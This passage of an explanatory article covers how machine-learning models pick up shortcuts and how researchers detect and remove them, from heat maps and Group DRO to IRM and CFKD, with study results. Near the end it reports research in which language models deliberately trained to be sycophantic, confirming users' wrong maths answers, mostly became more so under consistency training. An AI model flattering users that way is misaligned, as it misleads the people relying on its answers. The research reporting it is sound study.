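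Because the researchers planted these traces during training, the results show only what a detector can learn. To find out what detectors trained on the original recordings have learned, researchers must leave the training alone and edit only the test cases. Rubio and colleagues did this by adding four seconds of silence to the start of each fake. The error cost rose from 0.004 to about 0.26 for a network with fairly standard training, and from 0.203 to about 0.30 for a network whose training had included recordings with the silence trimmed off.

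The standard network's performance therefore worsened more, which supports the researchers' conclusion that it relied on silence. But the 65-fold increase exaggerates the contrast, because the standard network started with almost no errors and still finished with a lower cost than the other network. On the 2021 recordings, where the organisers had removed silence from the real voices, the same edit raised the standard network's cost by only 57%, but from a much higher starting point of 0.302, so the absolute rise was still about 0.17. Four seconds is also much longer than the silences in the training data, so some of the errors may have occurred because the recordings were unusual.

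Text is harder to edit, because removing a word can change what a sentence means. Ravuru and Srivastava automated the work for text classifiers:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. One pattern might be that the second sentence contains a negation.
2. The program runs the code on the data and keeps the patterns that predict a label, checking each on a separate set of examples.
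3. It looks for cases where the pattern is present but the label is a different one, and checks whether the classifier tends to give the wrong answer that the pattern suggests.
4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and a different model checks the result. If the classifier's probability for the suspected label falls clearly, it was using the pattern.

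On MultiNLI, ten patterns passed the second step. The classifier BERT relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa, a stronger model, relied on six. Neither used the pattern that paired "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although its odds ratio was 10.01, far above that of "never". A model therefore does not always learn a strong correlation in the data, and an audit of the dataset alone would have flagged all ten patterns for both models.

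The pipeline also found patterns that predicted the sentiment of film reviews, with average odds ratios of about 5. It could test 13 of them on BERT and confirmed none. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the correct result, because words of praise are part of what the task measures. But the edits had to preserve each review's sentiment, so they presumably replaced one word of praise with another. The result suggests that BERT did not depend on those patterns, but it could still have depended on words of praise in general.

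Some edits also made the original label wrong. In a check of 100, it still applied to 94. When several patterns occurred together, the program removed them all at once, so the measured effect is the most that any one of them could have had. The patterns cannot include a shortcut that nobody can write as a line of code, such as a topic or a style.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first two steps on RewardBench 2, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. In its safety questions, apologetic refusals predicted the preferred answer with an odds ratio of 161. They had no model to test, so this finding is only about the data. The correlation may not be a fault, since refusing is often the right answer to a dangerous request.

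### Heat maps

People have to suspect a feature before they can edit it. Explanation methods are meant to help them identify such features by showing which parts of an input affected a model's answer. For images, the result is usually a heat map in which the most influential pixels are brightest.

The study that found the tag on the horse pictures, by Lapuschkin and colleagues, used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the model's score for "horse" and divides it among the units of the layer below, according to how much each contributed. If unit j has relevance Rⱼ, the share that goes to unit i is

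Rⱼ × aᵢwᵢⱼ / (a₁w₁ⱼ + a₂w₂ⱼ + …)

where a is how active a unit is and w is the weight of its connection to unit j. Suppose the score is 4, of which 3 came from a unit that responds to the tag and 1 from a unit that responds to a horse's outline. The first unit gets a relevance of 3 and the second a relevance of 1. The method repeats this division, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels.

One heat map explains only one answer, and nobody can study thousands of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore shrank the heat maps to a common size and had a program group the similar ones, so that a person could look at a few from each group. The older classifier's horse pictures fell into four groups. It had used the horse and rider in one group, the hurdles and other surroundings of riding in another, and the source tag in the remaining two. The tag had two groups because it sat in a different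 place in upright pictures than in wide ones. The researchers did not need to suspect the tag beforehand to find it this way. They then confirmed that the classifier used it by pasting the tag onto a picture of a car.

The tag was an easy case because it was small, visible and confined to a corner. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for. They planted artefacts in training images, confirmed that the resulting models relied on them, and tried three kinds of explanation: heat maps, scores for how much a model uses a named concept, and lists of the training examples that most affected an answer. None reliably revealed an unknown artefact, and they did especially badly with a blurred background, which people can hardly see. Heat maps also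 sometimes pointed to an artefact that the model was not using.

This is a serious problem for medical images, where many traces have no particular location. A heat map shows which regions affected a model's output, but the person reading it has to guess which features in those regions mattered. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, most regions of an X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital. If a network used scanner noise within the lungs, its heat map would highlight the lungs, and a radiologist would probably find that reassuring. Grouping such heat maps wouldn't help, since they would all look sensible.

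A heat map that highlights the expected features is therefore weak evidence that a model is sound. One that highlights something unexpected is more useful, because it suggests an edit to the input that can show whether the model relies on a shortcut.

Heat maps of this kind also need a score to explain, and many large models begin without one because they first learn patterns from unlabeled data, which is called unsupervised learning. Kauffmann and colleagues instead asked which parts of two images made a model treat them as similar, and found the text-like annotations that had linked COVID X-rays. According to heise's *Smart Hans effect*, they saw a similar problem with an image of a piece of wood in anomaly detection, where a model learns what normal products look like and flags the rest. They warn that such errors could affect factory inspections and recommend checking the unsupervised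 model itself, not just the tools built on it. But the X-ray annotations were again visible, so the study doesn't answer the objection from Adebayo and colleagues.

Some newer tools search the numbers a network produces from a picture, rather than the picture itself. *ShortKit-ML* runs many such detectors at once, and its tests show why one is not enough. On artificial data with no shortcut, 3 of 12 detectors raised an alarm. Requiring at least seven to agree removed the false alarms but would also have missed the weakest planted shortcut, which only five detected. These detectors also show only that a network's internal numbers contain the trace. The network's last layer may not use it, and checking that still requires changing the trace and seeing whether the answer changes.

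## What removes these shortcuts, and at what cost?

Once developers have confirmed that a model relies on a trace they don't want it to use, they can change the data, the training or the finished model. Most of these fixes lower accuracy somewhat on data where people still leave the trace. In the invented clinic, for example, a model that ignores the doctor's mark can score at most 85% instead of 95%.

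### Collecting the data differently

The most reliable fix is to collect the data so that the trace doesn't predict the label. Staff can standardise collection by handling every case alike, for example by scanning everybody on one machine before any doctor has marked anything. They can also assign cases at random, for example by tossing a coin to choose between two scanners, so that any differences between the scans from each machine are not linked to the disease.

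Neither approach can repair existing records. Random assignment is also impossible when staff have a medical reason for the choice, such as when a patient is too unstable to be moved to the radiology department. And a model trained on images from one standardised machine may do badly on another.

Developers who already have their data can balance it instead. Suppose the clinic has 1,000 scans, and the mark is on 475 of the 500 diseased scans and 25 of the 500 healthy ones. If the developers keep 25 scans from each of the four groups (diseased or healthy, with or without the mark), the mark no longer predicts the disease, but they have thrown away 900 scans. They could keep all the scans and count each of the 50 that break the pattern 19 times, but a large network may simply memorise those 50.

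Balancing also requires a record of the trace, and it becomes impractical when there are many traces. Ten yes-or-no traces and a yes-or-no label make 2,048 combinations, most of which would have no examples in a typical hospital's data.

### Dropping inputs and rewriting examples

A trace of a human decision is easy to delete when it has its own entry in the record, and deleting it sometimes does no harm, as with the time of day in the kidney model. But a model may still infer the same information from other entries, just as it can partly infer asthma from wheezing. In images, the trace is harder to delete because it is often spread across many pixels, as in the pneumonia X-rays.

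Another option is to edit examples so that only the features that should determine the label change. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019), crowd workers edited film reviews just enough to reverse the sentiment. A negative review of a horror film became a positive review of the same film, so the word "horror" appeared once with each label. Classifiers trained only on the original reviews did worse on the edited ones, while classifiers trained on both did well on both.

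Editing examples by hand takes a lot of work, and the results depend on what the editors choose to change. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2022) found that a model can come to ignore useful features that the editors left alone. Edits can also introduce a new clue, as with the reward models that began to penalise lists.

Software can alter images more cheaply, though the results may be less realistic. Kirichenko and colleagues report results for Stylized ImageNet, a set of photographs repainted by a program so that an object's texture no longer indicates what it is. When an image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, a network trained on ordinary photographs classified it by shape 21.4% of the time, and one trained only on repainted pictures did so 81.4% of the time. But the second network was only 60.3%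 accurate on ordinary photographs, compared with 76.0% for the first. A network trained on both kinds of picture was 74.6% accurate on ordinary photographs but classified by shape only 34.7% of the time. Texture is not a human trace, but developers who repaint images to hide a scanner's marks could face the same trade-off.

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a rule that fails on a few rare cases can still win. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

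choose h to minimise the largest of L₁(h), L₂(h), …, Lₘ(h)

Here L₁(h) is the average loss of rule h on group 1, and so on up to Lₘ(h) for group m. Each group is usually one combination of label and trace, so the clinic has four groups. A rule that follows the mark misclassifies every diseased scan without a mark, while a rule that uses only the tissue is right 85% of the time in every group. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and updates the model to reduce the weighted loss.

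*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) found that Group DRO alone is not enough for large networks. In the paper's Waterbirds dataset, only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show waterbirds on land. A network can memorise all 56, after which its training loss is near zero in every group and Group DRO has little left to reduce. When the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, models trained with Group DRO and with ordinary training were both 41.1% accurate on blond men, the worst group.

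To fix this, the researchers made memorising harder, either by stopping training early or by strongly penalising large weights in the network. With a strong penalty, worst-group accuracy on the hair task was 86.7% for Group DRO and 37.8% for ordinary training. They also added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a number they tuned. This gives more emphasis in training to small groups, which have the largest gap between training and test accuracy.

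Kirichenko and colleagues used a method that needs less computation. The network had usually encoded the birds already, so they kept the rest of it and replaced its last layer with a logistic regression. They fitted the regression ten times on different balanced samples and averaged the weights. Once the network has processed the pictures, the fitting takes minutes, even for more than a million pictures.

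The table compares these methods with two simpler ones. The MultiNLI groups combine the label with whether the second sentence contains a negation. Crowd workers had overused negations when writing contradictions.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | MultiNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 98.1% | 65.9% |
| Ordinary training on a balanced subset | 89.1% | not given | 68.9% |
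| Training twice, with extra weight on the first model's mistakes | 86.7% | 93.3% | 72.6% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 77.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 94.2% | 74.7% |

The averages are for pictures in the same proportions as in the training set. Last-layer retraining tripled the average error rate, from 1.9% to 5.8%, but cut the worst group's error rate from about 25% to 7%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the model will be given pictures of waterbirds on land. On MultiNLI, average accuracy fell by less than two points with either Group DRO or last-layer retraining.

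The Waterbirds gains depend partly on tuning. Ordinary training scored 60.0% on the worst group in one of Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, 63.7% after a wider search for good settings, and 74.9% here. Last-layer retraining also benefited from held-out pictures that included more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set. Sagawa and colleagues could create such a set because they pasted the birds onto the backgrounds themselves. They warn that choosing settings would be harder and noisier in practice, where held-out data are usually as skewed as the training data.

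The last layer can only reweight features that reach it. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) note that networks sometimes discard important features in earlier layers. They fitted the new classifier on features selected from every layer, which improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

### When the list of groups is wrong

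Group DRO needs group labels for every training example, and last-layer retraining needs them for the balanced set it trains on. Training twice needs them only to choose its settings.

The labels don't have to be perfect. On the hair task, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the label for gender with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 78.9%, still far above the 37.8% that ordinary training achieved.

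Leaving out a group altogether is more serious. Gourabathina and colleagues proved that any division of a population into groups has at least one group whose omission causes a problem for Group DRO. Either ordinary training already does as well as possible on the remaining groups, so Group DRO gains nothing, or Group DRO can produce a model that does worse than ordinary training on the omitted group. The proof doesn't show that every omission does harm, but a hospital that balances its data by scanner and not by ward could be making a harmful one without knowing it.

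Their own method needs no group labels. It finds the examples where an ordinary model gave the recorded label a low probability, then identifies the few directions in the network's features along which those examples vary most. It corrects the model's scores only along those directions. This raised worst-group accuracy by 6.1 points on intensive-care records and by 0.9 points on heart patients. The method treats the recorded label as correct, so if doctors missed a diagnosis that the model got right, it will count this as the model's mistake and try to correct it.

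### Removing a known confounder

Developers can also train a network so that its features no longer reveal the confounder. Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020), in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, did this with three connected parts. One turns the image into features, the second predicts the disease from the features, and the third, the adversary, predicts the confounder from them. In outline, the first two parts are trained to minimise

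loss on the disease − λ × loss on the confounder

while the adversary is trained to make its own loss as small as possible. The number λ sets how much the confounder matters. The feature extractor gains whenever the adversary fails, so it learns features that are useful for the disease but not for the confounder.

The researchers tested this on brain scans of 122 people with HIV and 223 without. The people with HIV were older on average, so a network could do fairly well by estimating age. To check for this, the researchers compared networks on a subset in which both groups had the same age distribution. Accuracy, averaged over the two groups, was 68.4% for an ordinary network and 74.2% for the adversarial one. The ordinary network recognised 36.3% of the younger people with HIV, and the adversarial one recognised 62.7%. Ages predicted from the ordinary network's features had a correlation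 of 0.95 with true age, compared with 0.12 for the adversarial network's.

Matching the groups by age before training would have excluded 101 of the 223 people without HIV. The adversarial network used everyone, and its accuracy on the full set was 74.1%, slightly higher than the ordinary network's 71.6%. A second test predicted adolescents' sex from brain scans, with puberty as the confounder. There, the adversarial network lowered accuracy on the full set from 90.3% to 88.8% but raised accuracy on adolescents in early puberty from 79.5% to 87.8%.

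Zhao and colleagues trained the adversary only on people who shared a label. In the HIV study, it was trained on people without HIV. The disease itself seems to speed up brain ageing, so removing every sign of age would have removed part of the task signal. In the sex test, accuracy on the subset matched for puberty was 88.5% when the adversary was trained only on boys, 84.3% when it was trained only on girls and 83.3% when it was trained on everyone. The ordinary network scored 87.3%, so two of the three versions did worse than no correction.

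### Why the right constraint depends on what causes the label

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, explain why it matters whether a correction compares everyone or only people with the same label. They call a model counterfactually invariant to a trace if changing only the trace and whatever it affects would not change the model's answer. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the trace, so researchers must look for patterns that an invariant model would produce in ordinary data. Those patterns depend on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label.

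In diagnosis, the label causes the input, because a disease changes how a scan looks. The right constraint therefore requires the model's score to be independent of the trace among cases with the same label. Suppose 60% of older patients and 20% of younger ones have a disease. A perfect model flags the same share of each group, so a constraint that compared all patients would penalise it for depending on age. Among patients with the same label, its answers don't depend on age, because it flags every ill patient and no healthy one.

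Now suppose a model predicts from the text of a review whether readers will vote it helpful. Readers vote after reading, so the input causes the label. Suppose also that gardeners vote more generously than gamers, although gardening and game reviews are equally good. A model that based its scores only on quality would give both kinds the same average score, so the right constraint compares scores across all reviews. Among the reviews voted helpful, those about games would be better on average, because gamers are harder to please. A constraint that compared only reviews with the same label would penalise the model for giving those reviews higher scores.

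The rule for the second case assumes that a common cause links the trace and the label. If the link comes from how somebody selected the examples, comparing cases with the same label can be right after all, so a developer has to know how the data were produced before choosing a constraint. In Veitch and colleagues' experiments on product reviews, only the constraint that matched the causal structure made models more robust. A model can satisfy the right constraint without being invariant.

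### Comparing environments

The methods so far need somebody to name the trace or the groups. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs only to know which environment each example came from. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, look for features Φ and a classifier w that

minimise R₁(w, Φ) + R₂(w, Φ) + …, where w is the best classifier for Φ in every environment

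R₁ is the average loss in environment 1, and so on. Suppose the doctor's mark agrees with the label in 95% of cases at the first clinic and 70% at a second, while the tissue agrees in 85% at both. The best weight for the mark is 2.94 at the first clinic and 0.85 at the second, so no single classifier that uses the mark is best at both. The best weight for the tissue is 1.73 at both, so the tissue passes IRM's test. If doctors at both clinics marked scans with the same accuracy, the mark would pass too.

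IRM can also reject a good feature. Suppose half the patients at the first clinic have the disease but only 10% at the second. When the tissue looks abnormal, the chance of disease is 85% at the first clinic and 39% at the second. The best classifier based on tissue therefore differs between the clinics, although the disease looks the same at both. Disease rates often differ this much between hospitals, as pneumonia rates did between Mount Sinai and the NIH.

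Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimization (IRM) on handwritten digits whose colour matched the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test. Ordinary training scored about 17% on the test and IRM about 67%. The best possible score from shape alone was 75%, because the researchers had deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the digits.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved that such results depend on favourable conditions. In a simple linear setting, IRM is guaranteed to find the right features only if there are more environments than spurious features. If a hospital's records contained 50 independent spurious features, IRM would need data from more than 50 sites. Otherwise, a rule that uses spurious features can satisfy IRM's constraint and have a lower loss than the right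 rule. For nonlinear models such as neural networks, they showed that a model can nearly satisfy the practical version of the constraint and still behave like an ordinary model on data that differ enough from the training set, which are the data IRM was designed to handle.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ordinary training with IRM, Group DRO and other methods on seven image datasets with several environments each. They tuned every method with the same care, and none beat ordinary training by more than about one percentage point on average. On the coloured digits, IRM's lead almost disappeared when they chose its settings without using data from the test environment. These results don't contradict the Waterbirds results, because most of the seven datasets varied the style or location of the pictures and did not reverse a strong correlation.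 But the comparison suggests that careful tuning explained some of the gains credited to new methods.

In Gourabathina and colleagues' test on heart patients, IRM's worst-group accuracy was 89.9%, below the 93.3% of ordinary training. The researchers withheld the subgroup labels, which puts IRM at a disadvantage because it relies on comparing environments.

### Few data and a strong correlation

Most of these tests provided hundreds of exceptions for training, or a balanced set for choosing settings. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested five methods under conditions closer to those of a small medical study. They used 1,000 images per task, except for one naturally small dataset. Each rare group had eight images for training and two for choosing settings.

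Besides Group DRO and last-layer retraining, they tested three methods based on explanations of the model:

- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal numbers that corresponds to the trace, and removes it from every image.
- RR-ClArC uses the same direction but retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters each image just enough to change the model's answer. A teacher, who could be a human expert, then judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the model was fooled, and the altered image joins the training set with its original label.

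The table gives accuracy averaged over the four groups. Every method that needs group labels had correct ones. In the tissue tasks, the trace was slide colour, which differed between two hospitals. Slide colour was linked to both classes in one version and to only one class in the other.

| Task and trace | Uncorrected | Last layer | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
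| Smiling faces, watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Cancer in tissue, hospital (both classes) | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Cancer in tissue, hospital (one class) | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles, size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD came first on six of the nine datasets and was the only method that didn't need group labels. But Bender helped develop it, and the teacher in these experiments was a model trained on balanced data, which the other methods never had. A hospital would instead need an expert to judge thousands of altered images. CFKD also did nothing for one of the tissue tasks, and the researchers couldn't explain why. On the follicle task, the top methods scored so close together that chance could explain their order, since the test set had only about 150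 images.

Last-layer retraining was at a particular disadvantage. To treat all the methods equally, Delzer and Bender retrained the layer on images the network had already trained on, instead of held-out ones. On most tasks that meant 32 images. The network usually classified these perfectly already, so there was little error to correct. The method did much better on the follicles, where it had 372 images.

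Choosing settings was a problem for nearly every method. When a rare group has two images, a model's accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a long search over settings will find a model that gets both right by luck.

The researchers also tried to generate the group labels automatically by grouping heat maps, as Lapuschkin and colleagues had done. This worked well for a simple artificial trace but often failed on real images. In one tissue dataset, the program separated slides by whether they had a black bar across them and failed to detect the difference between hospitals. With automatic labels, RR-ClArC's accuracy on the follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, lower than that of the uncorrected model.

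### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers of language models sometimes use consistency training, which rewards a model for giving similar answers to related prompts. In one version, they take the model's answer to a neutral question and train the model to give the same answer when the user hints at a different one. This resembles counterfactual invariance, but nobody checks whether the repeated answer is right.

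*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven consistency training methods on open models that had first been trained to misbehave. Some of the models had learned to confirm whatever answer a user proposed to a maths problem. Consistency training reduced this sycophancy in only 25% of 174 runs and usually made it worse. These models were already sycophantic, so their own answers were poor examples to copy. Earlier researchers reported that consistency training reduces sycophancy, but they started with models that mostly answered neutral questions well.

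The increase averaged 19.8 points in two Llama base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. There was almost no change in the versions of the same models trained to follow instructions.

Other models had learned a spurious correlation in restaurant reviews between certain topics, such as ambience, and certain ratings. Consistency training reduced their reliance on it in about half of 173 runs, which is what chance would produce. There is evidence that consistency training entrenches sycophancy, but these results don't show that it entrenches shortcuts in general. They also give developers no reason to expect it to remove a shortcut.

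### Corrections that do not travel

A correction that works on one hospital's data may not work on another's. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, studied demographic shortcuts, in which a model uses signs of a patient's race, sex or age as clues to disease. They trained models on chest X-rays, skin photographs and eye images, and measured fairness by comparing how often the models made errors, such as missing a disease, in different groups of patients.

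Several correction methods reduced these gaps on new patients from the original source while keeping the models accurate. But when the researchers tested the models on data from elsewhere, those with the smallest gaps on the original source often didn't have the smallest gaps there. One likely reason is that a correction balances errors for a particular mix of patients, machines and diagnostic habits, which can all change between hospitals.

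Models whose features revealed the least about patients' demographics tended to be fairer in new places. Before releasing a model, a developer can measure how much its features reveal by trying to predict patients' race, sex or age from them, as Zhao and colleagues did with age. Models that reveal less are not always fairer, so a hospital that adopts a corrected model still needs to compare the model's error rates across demographic groups among its own patients.
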